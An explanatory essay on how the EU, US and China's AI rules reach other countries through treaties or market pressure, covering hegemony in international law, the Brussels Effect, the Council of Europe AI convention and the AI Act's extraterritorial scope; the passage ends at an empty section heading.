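# How a dominant jurisdiction's AI rules come to bind others: treaties and de facto adoption

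## What does it mean for one jurisdiction's AI rules to bind others?

Most of the binding rules on artificial intelligence come from a few governments. The European Union has the broadest statute, the AI Act of 2024, which sorts AI systems by risk and sets duties for the companies that build, sell or use them. The United States decides who abroad may buy the most advanced American-designed AI chips, and most companies that build the leading models are American. China makes rules for its own very large market and supplies a growing amount of AI to other countries. Other governments had no vote on these rules, but the rules often affect their companies and citizens. A dominant jurisdiction is a state or union whose market, technology or companies others cannot easily do without in a given field. Its rules can reach outsiders by treaty, when other governments accept them in law, or without any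 agreement, when outsiders would lose too much by ignoring them.

Suppose a company in Nairobi sells software that ranks job applicants, and its customers include employers in Germany, Kenya and Uganda. The EU's AI Act lists recruitment software as high-risk and requires risk management, technical documentation and human oversight for it, wherever the seller is based. The company must meet these requirements or give up its German customers. If it meets them, and a second, looser version for East Africa would cost more to maintain than it saves, the company has reason to sell the same version everywhere. An applicant in Kampala is then ranked by software designed to comply with EU law, although no treaty obliges Kenya or Uganda to apply that law.

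The company has a legal duty to follow EU law in its German sales. It has no such duty in its Ugandan sales, where it follows the EU's rules for commercial reasons and could switch to a looser version tomorrow. Germany must apply the Act because it is a party to the EU treaties, and has therefore accepted the power of the Union's institutions to make law for its members. The governments of Kenya and Uganda have no duty to apply it.

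A jurisdiction has legally recognised dominance when other states have accepted in law, usually by treaty, its special position or its power to make rules. It has influence-sustained dominance when others follow its rules because refusing would harm their interests, though they have no legal duty to comply. The two often occur together, and much confusion about AI regulation comes from treating evidence of one as evidence of the other.

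### Who is dominant in what

No jurisdiction is dominant in every respect. The EU has about 450 million inhabitants and roughly a sixth of world output, so a company that sells worldwide can hardly avoid its market. The AI Act's heaviest fines, for practices it bans outright, reach 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. However, few of the leading models come from Europe. The United States is strong in both models and hardware. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI found that about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's known AI supercomputers was in the United States and about 15 per cent was in China. American companies also design most of the processors in such machines, but a Taiwanese company manufactures the most advanced chips, using equipment that only the Dutch company ASML sells.

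A jurisdiction can have leverage over sellers because its market is large, or over buyers because it controls supply. The EU can keep the Nairobi company's program out of Germany without Kenya's consent, and the United States can likewise keep the chips out of Nairobi.

### Treaties, soft law and extraterritorial reach

A treaty is a written agreement under international law, between states or between states and bodies such as the EU. For most large treaties, signing signals support and obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose while ratification is pending, but it does not yet create the main obligations. A state consents to those by ratifying the treaty, for which many constitutions require a vote of the legislature (in the United States, two-thirds of the Senate). Even then, the main provisions do not bind the state until the treaty enters into force, normally after a set number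 of ratifications. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, for example, opened for signature in 1996 and needs ratification by 44 named states. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and several others on the list have not ratified it either, so after thirty years it is still not in force.

A government that has signed an agreement has a treaty obligation only if the agreement is a treaty in force that both sides have accepted. A treaty creates no duties for a state that has not joined it, and powerful states have used this rule to their advantage. *Imperial International Law* (Krisch, 2004) lists the Kyoto Protocol on climate, the statute of the International Criminal Court and the ban on landmines as agreements that the United States helped to shape and then did not join.

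A state can be bound by a treaty it accepted reluctantly. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies most of these rules, makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by the threat or use of force. On the usual reading, economic pressure does not have the same effect. A government that ratifies because it fears for its exports is therefore as bound as one that ratifies out of conviction, so a dominant jurisdiction can use its economic influence to obtain a valid treaty.

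A state's treaty obligations to other states can also differ from its domestic law. Some countries' courts apply treaties directly, while others wait for a statute. In the United States, a later act of Congress prevails over an earlier treaty in domestic law, though the other parties can still complain of the breach. Vagts (2001), in *Hegemonic International Law*, describes this doctrine as a favourite of Americans who want treaties to have only political and moral weight.

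Soft law consists of declarations, principles and codes that states or companies endorse without a legal duty to follow them, such as the AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies. Soft law can still be hard to ignore when it comes from an influential body. Krisch's leading example is the OECD, whose members draw up standards among themselves that outside states have to observe if they want access to the members' markets or other privileges. The states these standards target may have no say in drafting them. In the 1990s the OECD negotiated an investment agreement without the developing countries whose investment rules it was presumably meant to harmonise. The negotiations collapsed, partly because of protests against this exclusion.

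Extraterritorial reach means that a jurisdiction applies its own law to conduct or companies outside its territory. The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act*, counts two provisions of this kind in the Act. One covers companies anywhere that place AI systems on the EU market, and the other covers companies abroad whose systems produce output used in the EU. Such provisions are harder to enforce than to write, because European officials have no authority to search an office in Nairobi or seize a bank account there. They can, however, collect fines from the company's European assets or bar its product from the EU. The law's practical reach is therefore narrower than its reach on paper, and depends on how much the company has to lose in the EU.

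### Dominance in fact and dominance in law

The idea that law might recognise dominance fits poorly with official doctrine. The UN Charter bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members, and in 1979 the General Assembly passed a resolution against "hegemonism", with the United States and three other members opposed. Lawyers have nevertheless long tried to describe what happens when one state leads and the others follow.

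The classic account of hegemony is *Die Hegemonie*, a 1938 book by the German jurist Heinrich Triepel. According to the Norwegian newspaper Ny Tid, Triepel considered hegemony stronger than influence but weaker than domination. Mehring (2020), in *Ich müsste mich mit Triepel auseinandersetzen*, likewise reports that he strictly separated hegemony from imperial rule. The attitude of the followers makes this middle position possible. Triepel held that under hegemony, oppression gives way to "a feeling of joyful subordination".

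The distinction between fact and law is separate from that scale. *Hegemony and International Law* (1941), an article that draws extensively on Triepel's book, distinguishes "factual" from "legal" hegemony. It interprets the French government's 1936 call to eliminate hegemony from Europe as referring to the legal kind, a superior position with a basis in law, because no diplomatic note can abolish the fact that some states are stronger. Its example of factual hegemony becoming legal is the League of Nations. For most of the nineteenth century, the great powers had managed Europe's affairs by political means, largely outside the law. The League's Covenant then gave Britain, France, Italy and Japan permanent seats on its Council. The article quotes a leading English treatise, which concluded that the great powers' political hegemony now had a legal basis for the first time. Earlier editions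 of the treatise had denied that the Covenant changed the law on this point, so even specialists reading the text could disagree about where the line between the two kinds lay.

Halberstam (2020), in *Anti-Hegemony and Its Discontents*, objects that German debates about leadership in Europe still treat Triepel's 1938 book as a neutral analytical tool. Triepel opposed parliamentary democracy and welcomed Hitler's Enabling Act of 1933 as a "legal revolution", though he later moved away from the regime. On Halberstam's reading, the book presents hegemony as a legitimate way to restore a broken unity. This is a good objection to the idea of joyful subordination, but a much weaker one to the contrast between fact and law, which one can use without thinking that either sort of hegemony is desirable. Joyful subordination is also a poor description of the Nairobi company, which complies because it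 has calculated that doing so is in its interest.

Simpson (2004), in *Great Powers and Outlaw States*, defines the legal kind more exactly, under the name "legalised hegemony". Minor powers recognise the superior status of an elite of powerful states as a political fact, and from that fact certain constitutional privileges, rights and duties follow. Members of the elite treat each other as rough equals. The minor powers' recognition matters most, because without it a privilege is only a claim, even if a state has the power to act on it. In a later chapter, *Great Powers and Outlaw States Redux*, Simpson mentions the doctrine of pre-emptive self-defence as a possible attempt to extend legalised hegemony, and notes that the doctrine is far from widely accepted.

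The UN Security Council fits the definition closely. The Charter names five permanent members (China, France, Russia as successor to the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States), and any of them can veto a substantive decision. All 193 UN members have accepted this arrangement and a duty to carry out the Council's decisions, which amounts to a power to make rules for others. After the attacks of September 2001, the Council required every state to act against the financing of terrorism, a measure that Krisch calls quasi-legislative. No state had to ratify anything new, because members had already consented through the Charter.

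The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, gives some states a special status but no power to make rules for others. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, and five states qualify. They may keep their weapons for the time being but must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, while all other parties promise never to acquire any. Four other states have nuclear weapons without the status. India, for example, has had them for decades but does not qualify because it tested its first device in 1974, and it never joined the treaty.

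Legal recognition has taken far cruder forms. In a 1903 treaty with the United States, Cuba consented to American intervention for purposes that included maintaining a government "adequate for the protection of life, property, and individual liberty". Vagts, who thinks that "hegemonic international law" can exist and has existed, reports that the German jurist Carl Schmitt admired this clause for its vagueness. Under the treaty, Washington would decide whether a government was adequate. A stronger party may therefore gain more from the right to interpret a text than from anything the text explicitly grants.

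Not every treaty with a powerful state recognises that state's dominance. Most treaties give all parties the same formal rights, although some of these treaties mainly serve the interests of the party that drafted them. Treaties with equal rights create obligations but give no party a special position.

The US dollar is the standard example of the other kind of dominance. In 2025, according to the Bank for International Settlements, the dollar was on one side of about 89 per cent of all currency trades. No treaty requires this, though the International Monetary Fund's original rules of 1944 gave the dollar some support by having members state the value of their currencies in gold or in dollars. An amendment that took effect in 1978 removed that provision, and the dollar kept its role. Dollar payments normally pass through American banks, which extends the reach of American law to foreign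 companies that use dollars. In 2018 the United States restored its sanctions on Iran, and the EU responded by forbidding European companies to comply with them. The French oil company Total still left its Iranian gas project. American banks took part in more than 90 per cent of its financing operations. Total was under the EU's jurisdiction but followed American policy against the EU's express wishes, which makes this a very clear case of influence without legal recognition.

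An actor's reasons for adopting another jurisdiction's rules are separate from whether it is legally bound by them. Political scientists tend to classify by motive. Daase, Deitelhoff and Witt, in *The Elephant in the Room of International Relations*, describe research on "authority" as the study of why actors obey commands they regard as rightful, and research on "hegemony" as the study of the unequal economic, military or cultural means by which some actors steer others. They also report an objection to the first approach, which is that many weak actors have no real alternative to obedience, so calling their compliance voluntary is misleading. All of these motives can be present whether or not the rules are legally binding. A state may ratify a treaty under pressure, and a company may adopt a foreign safety rule because its engineers think the rule is sensible.

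### "De jure" and the four Brussels effects

*De jure* means "in law" and *de facto* means "in fact". Most discussion of the AI Act's foreign influence takes place in the literature on the Brussels Effect. Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the term "Brussels Effect", describes a de facto effect, in which companies voluntarily extend EU rules to their operations worldwide, and a de jure effect, in which foreign governments write similar rules into their own law. Neither involves a treaty, though a reader of Simpson or Vagts would expect de jure dominance to be the kind that states have accepted by treaty. A "de jure Brussels Effect" in Brazil means that Brazil has put similar rules into its own law, usually without owing the EU any legal obligation.

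Greenleaf complains that people use "the Brussels effect" loosely for any of these, and distinguishes four of them. The Nairobi company can illustrate how they differ.

The first case is extraterritorial application, where the Act itself covers the company's sales in Germany. Greenleaf classes this as de jure, a legal extension of EU sovereignty. The company has a legal duty under EU law, but Kenya has not agreed to it.

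If Kenya's parliament passed an AI statute modelled on the EU's, that would be legislative emulation, or domestic copying. Greenleaf calls this de jure too, and gives Chile as the example for AI. The most important precedent is the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which many countries have copied in large part. On Greenleaf's account, they did this through legislation, not as a result of the corporate behaviour that Bradford made famous.

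Of the four behaviours, Greenleaf classes only that one as de facto. A plainer name for it is "market adoption". It happened in Kampala, where the company supplied a product with European features to customers whom European law does not protect. The article's example is Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. The conditions that make one worldwide version cheaper for a company than two are a separate subject.

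The last effect works through international agreements and standards. The EU may get its preferences into a treaty, such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI, or into a text like the OECD's AI Principles, and other countries then implement it. Greenleaf calls the resulting legislation "de jure at one remove". Technical standards also belong in this group, since national standards bodies often follow international ones. The group is too broad for present purposes, because a convention in force binds its parties, the OECD's principles bind nobody, and a technical standard is voluntary until a law or contract refers to it.

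So the label "de jure" covers an EU regulation, a Chilean statute and a statute that implements a treaty, because all three are law. But only the third might fulfil a duty that one state owes to others.

### Four tests

Labels settle little, then, and it is more useful to put the same few questions to each rule.

*To whom is the duty owed?* One practical test is who could complain of a breach. If Kenya had ratified a convention on AI and ignored it, the other parties could complain. If the Nairobi company sells a non-compliant program in Germany, the German authorities can act against the company, but no other state has a claim against Kenya. If the company removes the European features from its Ugandan version, nobody has a legal complaint under the Act. A duty owed by one state to others indicates a treaty obligation, whereas the German example points to domestic law and the Ugandan example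 to no law.

Treaties and de facto adoption differ more in the kind of consequence that follows from leaving than in its severity. A party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw on three months' notice if it declares that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, as North Korea announced it was doing in 2003. Total had no treaty to leave, yet found defiance prohibitively expensive. A state that breaks a treaty commits a legal wrong, for which others may claim redress or take lawful countermeasures. A company that stops following a foreign rule outside the rule's legal scope loses sales, finance or supplies, but commits no legal wrong. Treaty-breakers may lose sales too, so the test is whether any consequence would remain if the commercial one disappeared.

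*Who may change the rule?* An amendment to the UN Charter needs ratification by two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent ones, so the weaker states cannot remove the five's privilege and the five cannot enlarge it alone. The EU can amend the AI Act whenever its own institutions agree, and the Nairobi company will have to adapt although Kenya has no vote. American officials can likewise rewrite a licensing rule for chips without the consent of any buyer's government. Dominant states often prefer domestic law to treaties, partly because they can change it alone. *International Law in Times of Hegemony* (Krisch 2005) traces this preference through Spanish, British and American dominance. The test also covers who may interpret the rule, as the Cuban treaty showed.

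*Does the duty survive the loss of power?* A legal position can outlast the power that justified it, and China's seat on the Security Council is the most striking example. The government that held the seat in 1945 lost the mainland in 1949 and retreated to Taiwan, but it kept the seat and the veto for another 22 years, until the General Assembly voted in 1971 to transfer China's representation to Beijing. Influence without a legal duty is less durable. If Total had found its finance elsewhere, American sanctions would have lost most of their hold on it at once. Influence can still persist for a while. Habits and sunk costs can keep a company on a foreign standard for years after the reason for adopting it has gone, and Krisch expects rules that others regard as legitimate, whatever their form, to outlast the decline of the power that made them "for some time at least". But a company that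 follows a standard out of habit has no duty to continue, and competition from a cheaper product can make it stop.

If the tests conflict, the first should probably carry the most weight because it directly addresses whether another state has a legal claim, while the others concern the consequences of having one.

### A domestic law on a foreign model

Brazil's general data-protection law shows why the conflict matters. Congress passed it in 2018, shortly after the GDPR began to apply, and closely followed the European model in its principles, individual rights and application to companies abroad. Despite its European origins, it is fully binding as Brazilian law. A Brazilian authority enforces it and can fine a company up to 2 per cent of its revenue in Brazil, within a cap.

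The shopkeeper owes this duty to the Brazilian state and to the customers, not to the EU. Copying the GDPR did not give the EU a treaty right to have Brazil keep the law, so Brazil's Congress could repeal it without the repeal itself wronging the EU. But the EU lets personal data flow without further safeguards only to countries whose protection it judges adequate, and a country that dismantles its data law puts that treatment at risk. This is influence in the strict sense, because the EU may grant or withdraw the benefit under its own statute.

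The result on the third test is mixed. Amending the GDPR doesn't change the Brazilian text, and Brazil's legislators and courts are free to diverge from EU law, but they know that the EU may reconsider its judgment if they do. On the fourth test, the Brazilian duty would last until Congress repealed the law, even if the EU's market lost all its importance. It would last because of Brazil's constitution, however, and the EU would have no continuing right.

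An AI statute modelled on the EU's, in Chile or anywhere else, would work the same way. It would legally bind citizens and companies, but the state could still repeal it. How much such a law owes to foreign influence is harder to establish than whether it binds, because legislators may adopt similar wording for different reasons. They may copy to protect exports, to save work by using a finished text, or because they agree with it. Brazil had its own reasons to want a data law, and comparing its text with the EU's cannot show how much those reasons mattered.

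## Do any treaties on AI carry one power's rules to other states?

If Brazil ratified a treaty that reproduced the main duties of the EU's AI Act, it would owe those duties to the other parties, and repealing a Brazilian law modelled on the Act would breach international law. The closest existing treaty is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024 and is not yet in force. Even if it enters into force, it will bind other states to little of what the AI Act requires, because the negotiators kept the text general enough for governments with very different laws to join.

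The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, has 46 member states, including all 27 EU members as well as Britain, Turkey, Switzerland and Ukraine. It is best known for the European Convention on Human Rights and the court in Strasbourg that applies it. Some of its treaties also have parties outside Europe, such as the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, which the United States and Japan have joined.

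### Who drafted the convention

One Council of Europe committee studied the idea of an AI treaty from 2019 to 2021, and a successor negotiated the text from 2022 to 2024. Only member states could vote. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) lists eleven other states that took part as observers, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Australia and five Latin American countries, but not China.

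The drafting group met in private, and Stoyanova (2025) found in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the public documents from the plenary sessions do not show what individual states wanted. Hoxtell (2025) used interviews instead and concluded in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks.

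The Commission's main concern was the AI Act, which was still going through the EU's legislature. Commission officials deliberately slowed the negotiations until the EU's member states gave them a mandate in November 2022, and serious bargaining began only the following spring. They wanted a treaty that reflected the EU's approach and, above all, did not conflict with the Act. The American negotiators had no comprehensive federal law to build on and did not want to act before Congress did. They pressed for high-level principles and for a treaty that covered only governments' own use of AI. Canada, Japan and the UK also argued for flexibility, especially on private companies.

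The EU gave way on detail. According to Hoxtell, the Commission and many EU governments, including those of Germany and France, thought wide membership mattered more than an ambitious text. They gave up little, since the AI Act would apply inside the EU regardless of the treaty's terms. Stoyanova's review of the published drafts is consistent with this account: the concrete level of protection fell during drafting, partly because negotiators decided to regulate private actors only indirectly.

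### What the parties would owe each other

All the convention's duties fall on governments. The text that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature requires each party to "adopt or maintain" measures to keep AI systems consistent with human rights and to protect democratic institutions from them. It also sets out principles on dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. People whose rights an AI system may significantly affect must be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to contest a decision. Governments must also have measures to assess and reduce risks, including, where appropriate, testing systems before their first use.

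Because of the word "maintain", a party can meet its obligations with laws it already has. According to the explanatory report, the treaty is not meant to create new human rights obligations, and guidance without legal force may count as a measure. A state with good laws on discrimination and data protection might therefore ratify the treaty and change very little.

Article 3 treats public and private users of AI differently. Suppose Japan ratifies the convention and a Japanese ministry ranks job applicants with the Nairobi company's software. Japan would have to apply the convention to the ministry. If a Japanese supermarket used the same software for hiring, Japan would have to "address risks and impacts", but it could choose how. It would formally declare that it will either apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors or take "other appropriate measures", and it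 could amend the declaration at any time. According to the explanatory report, voluntary measures are one way to meet this duty.

Early declarations differ. Norway has chosen to apply the principles and obligations to private actors, Ukraine has chosen other measures, and the EU will apply them through the AI Act. CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports that the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the text "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors". The objection is serious because private companies build most of the systems in question. The treaty allows no reservations except one for federal states, so Article 3 gives parties much of the flexibility that reservations would give them in other treaties.

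The convention does not cover national defence, and the drafters took the wording of this exclusion from the Council of Europe's founding statute. Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, though they must still respect other international law, including human rights law. Ordinary police work remains covered unless national security is at stake. Research on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. The AI Act has comparable exclusions for defence, national security and research, so neither text restricts governments' military AI.

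A Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of all the governments that have ratified, would handle monitoring. Each party would report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference could recommend interpretations, which the explanatory report says are not legally binding but should be taken into account in good faith. It could not fine anyone and would have no fixed schedule of meetings. ICT4Peace's *The first international treaty on AI governance* fairly calls this institutional support "relatively light". Each government would also need an independent domestic body to oversee compliance.

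If Japan ratified the convention and then ignored it, the other parties could complain. But the treaty doesn't refer disputes to a court, so the two sides would have to settle the matter by negotiation or another peaceful means they both accepted. A party can also withdraw easily, with about three months' notice and without giving the kind of reason that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires.

### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

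The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatories in late October 2026, the same number as in June, when Albania signed. Fifteen are members of the Council of Europe, and the others are the EU, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Only the EU had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

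The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. As of October, only the EU, which is not a member, had ratified it, so it needs four more, including at least three from member states. It enters into force at least three months after these conditions are met, so it cannot do so before 2027.

Unlike a declaration, the convention is the kind of document that can bind states, but for now no government owes another the main duties it sets out. Writers often obscure this by calling the convention "binding". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as the only binding international AI instrument, while *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) calls it non-binding as of March 2026, though the disagreement is mostly about wording.

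The United States signed the treaty on 5 September 2024, under President Biden, but has not ratified it. Its signature was still on the October list. Under the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty but not yet ratified it must not defeat the treaty's purpose. The United States never ratified that convention either, though it accepts many of its rules as customary international law, which is unwritten law that arises when states follow a general practice because they believe it is legally required. At most, then, the US signature creates a weak duty that the United States could end with a letter, as it did for the International Criminal Court in 2002. Ratification looks unlikely under the present administration. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to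 assert centralised control over AI.

The other signatories have also been slow to ratify. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) summarises an analysis by the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law", meaning that governments gain a reputation for supporting a binding treaty before it binds them to much. Some of the delay is just the time that parliaments and ministries need. But the article suggests that governments may also be wary of the Conference of the Parties, which could gradually build shared expectations and narrow their room to regulate, perhaps while competitors stay outside the treaty. The EU had less reason to hesitate because it already had a law it could use to implement the treaty.

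No EU member has signed separately, so the three ratifications needed from Council of Europe members will probably have to come from the fifteen non-EU members that have signed. Seven of these are candidates for EU membership, including Albania and Ukraine, and must bring their laws into line with the EU's before they join. Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway already adopt most of the EU's single-market law through the European Economic Area. The convention would give these ten a second, much vaguer reason to do what they have promised or need to do anyway. It would matter more for countries such as Britain, Canada or Japan, which have no comparable commitment to EU law.

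Kenya cannot sign the convention. Until it is in force, only Council of Europe members, the EU and the states that helped to draft it can join. Afterwards, the Council of Europe may invite others, but only if every existing party agrees. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) counted five countries from the Global Majority (the world outside the rich West) in the negotiations and none among the signatories by July 2025. Of the five, Uruguay has since signed, but Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico and Peru have not.

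### How much of the AI Act is in the treaty?

Negotiators finished the two texts at almost the same time (Presno Linera and Meuwese, 2025, *Regulating AI from Europe*), and the overlap is easy to overestimate.

The closest match is the definition of an AI system, which is nearly identical in the convention and the Act. But the explanatory report attributes the convention's wording to a definition that the OECD revised in November 2023, and the EU was importing a definition too. The Commission's original proposal listed technical approaches that counted as AI. *The Brussels Side-Effect* (Almada and Radu, 2024) reports that EU lawmakers dropped the list to align the Act with international definitions, notably the OECD's.

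The Act assigns uses of AI to risk categories in advance, so the Nairobi company can look up recruitment software, find it listed as high-risk and see which documents to prepare. The convention has no such categories. It requires governments to make their measures "graduated and differentiated" according to the severity and likelihood of harm, and the explanatory report mentions staff recruitment only as one setting where harm might occur. Stoyanova argues that this general wording does not necessarily weaken the obligations, since governments must still meet the standards of human rights law. She may be right, but exporting EU law depends on detail, and a Japanese official could not reconstruct the Act's requirements from the treaty.

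The Act also bans some practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring. The convention only requires each party to assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on uses it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Two parties could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same system and both comply.

Finally, the Act, unlike the convention, has special duties for developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) includes eight jurisdictions that negotiated or signed the convention, and concludes that none of them took on an obligation directed at such models by doing so.

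Almada and Radu nevertheless argued that the EU was using the convention to spread its own approach. They reasoned that the EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the AI Act mainly on its power over the single market and wrote it as a product-safety law. Product-safety law works well for faults that engineers can specify and test for, but poorly for protecting broader values such as democracy. The Council of Europe had no such limit on its powers, so its treaty could have made up for the Act's weaknesses. If the EU made the treaty more like the Act, the treaty would spread those weaknesses instead.

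According to Hoxtell's interviews, which partly support this, the Act guided the EU's entire negotiating position. The final text also has a clause for the EU's benefit. Under Article 27, EU members and other parties bound by EU rules apply those rules in their relations with one another, provided they respect the convention's purpose. When the EU decided to sign, it specified that it would implement the convention exclusively through the AI Act and other EU law.

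But Almada and Radu wrote before the negotiations ended. They acknowledged that the draft they examined, from December 2023, already differed substantially from the Act, and the finished treaty is not a product-safety regime. Later evidence suggests that the EU mostly used its influence to protect the Act from the treaty, by making sure that ratification would not require it to change its own law. Few other governments could have obtained this advantage, but it falls short of imposing the Act on anyone else. Article 27 gives the EU no authority over other parties, and the convention applies in full between them and the EU. The freedom to choose in Article 3 is due at least as much to the United States as to the EU.

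The convention would constrain the EU in one respect. The EU can amend the AI Act without asking Japan, but every party must accept an amendment to the convention. If the EU weakened the Act below the convention's standards, the other parties could complain, but they would struggle to prove a breach because those standards are so general.

The convention could carry more EU law later. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) describes framework conventions as the first of two steps, in which states agree on general terms before working out the specifics. The 1985 convention on the ozone layer, for example, contained few firm commitments, and the Montreal Protocol added limits on particular chemicals two years later. The AI convention's preamble likewise refers to possible further instruments. The EU would have a considerable advantage in any such negotiation because it already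 has a detailed law, but each state would be free to refuse the result.

The European Court of Human Rights could also give the AI convention's principles some legal force against a government that never ratified that convention. The court often consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights, and Stoyanova thinks the AI convention's principles could guide it. In a 2008 case against Turkey, the court even relied on provisions that Turkey had not accepted. Such a judgment would apply the Council of Europe's principles, though, rather than the AI Act's.

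### The UN, China and Britain

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies by resolution in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence for governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others, which the resolution scheduled to meet in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body can impose duties on states. Scientific advice can help bring about a treaty, as it did with the 1992 climate convention, which followed the first report of the UN's climate panel by two years. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* is sceptical that the UN will reach a treaty on AI, and compares the effort to the UN treaty that prohibits nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

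The Security Council is the UN body that could bind every member. In principle, it could order states to control some dangerous use of AI, much as it ordered them to act against the financing of terrorism in 2001. China and the United States could each veto such an order, so it could hardly impose one's rules against the other's wishes.

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as the likely headquarters. Organisations of states are normally founded by treaty, so this one could create obligations, but a treaty that only required members to meet and pay dues would not carry China's rules to other states. China's legal power over other members would depend on how the treaty allocated votes and whether it let the organisation adopt binding decisions. At the International Monetary Fund, the United States has about 16 per cent of the votes and the most important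 decisions need 85 per cent, so it has a veto that the other members have accepted in law. A similar arrangement for China in the new organisation would give it legally recognised dominance in AI.

The newest proposal came from Britain on 30 November 2026, when the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said that Britain would use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20, a group of large economies, works by declaration and has already endorsed non-binding AI principles based on the OECD's. A compact in the same form would create no treaty obligation, even if every member endorsed it. To create one, governments would have to write the compact as a treaty and ratify it. So far only the EU has ratified the Council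 of Europe's AI convention, which is much less demanding.

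## Why do companies outside Europe follow EU AI rules?

The AI Act binds many foreign companies without any treaty, because they sell in the EU or supply work that Europeans use. Market adoption means following the Act where it does not legally apply, such as when serving customers in Uganda or Texas. Good evidence of such adoption is scarce so far, and the Act's most demanding duties do not apply until December 2027. The best-known statistic on the Act's influence abroad is that 47 per cent of the companies citing it are based outside the EU, but this figure does not separate adoption from legal compliance.

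### Who is legally bound

Article 2 of the EU AI Act defines the law's scope mainly by where people sell and use AI. It covers providers, who develop an AI system or model and supply it under their own name, whenever they place it on the EU market. It also covers organisations in the EU that use AI, importers and distributors who bring foreign systems in, and providers and users in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union".

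The last clause applies broadly. Suppose a German employer pays the Nairobi company to screen applicants, and the company runs its program on its own servers in Kenya and emails back a shortlist. The Act applies because the employer uses the shortlist in Germany, even though the company has sold no software there. The Act's preamble refers to output "intended" for use in the EU, which would probably exclude a company whose work reached a German reader by accident. The article itself doesn't contain that word, so this exclusion is open to dispute.

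Some companies will try to stay outside the Act's reach. The National Law Review's *Extraterritorial Scope of the EU AI Act* (2026) advises companies that use high-risk AI abroad to write contracts that keep the systems and their output out of the EU where appropriate.

The Act excludes defence, national security and research, along with most testing before a product goes on sale. It also exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, banned or need a transparency notice. These exemptions apply wherever the developer is based.

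A foreign provider of a high-risk system must appoint a representative in the EU, and importers must check the system's paperwork, so the authorities have someone inside the EU they can act against. Fines for banned practices go up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. An opinion piece in The Brussels Times lists these fines among the main reasons the Act may spread. The maximum for most other breaches, including breaches of the high-risk duties, is €15 million or 3 per cent, and small companies face the lower of the two amounts. If the Nairobi company has a turnover of €5 million, its maximum fine for neglecting the high-risk duties is €150,000, and losing its German customers would probably cost it more.

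### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford's theory of the Brussels Effect explains when one market's rules spread without anyone else's agreement. It has five conditions:

- **Market size.** The market must be so large that companies would rather comply than give it up.
- **Regulatory capacity.** The regulator needs the expertise to write workable rules and the power to punish breaches.
- **Stringent rules.** Its rules must be stricter than other countries', because a product that meets the strictest standard can usually be sold under looser ones as well.
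- **Inelastic targets.** The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away. A bank can shift capital out of a jurisdiction with strict financial rules, but a software seller cannot move Europe's consumers to Singapore.
- **Non-divisibility.** It must be impractical, for legal, technical or economic reasons, to run one version of the product or business for Europe and another for everyone else.

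According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, a journal article on whether the theory fits the AI Act, Bradford demonstrated the effect in fields that include competition policy, environmental standards, health and safety, and data protection. In several of these fields, the products are physical goods made in factories. Software is easier to change for one region, so the fifth condition is the one AI may not meet.

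In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) adapted the conditions while the Act was still a proposal. They argue that the market must be large and also served by multinational companies, because a firm that sells only in Europe has no foreign customers to whom it could extend the rules. They treat elasticity as a matter of how many customers, inside and outside the EU, would give up a product if compliance made it more expensive or worse. If many Europeans did, the EU market would shrink and companies would have less reason to stay in it.

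Their most useful change is to treat non-divisibility as a comparison between the cost of keeping two versions of a product and the cost of giving everyone the European version. Keeping two versions is expensive if the EU's rules affect a decision made early in development, because the company must maintain two sets of technology. It is cheap if the product already differs from country to country.

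### One version or two

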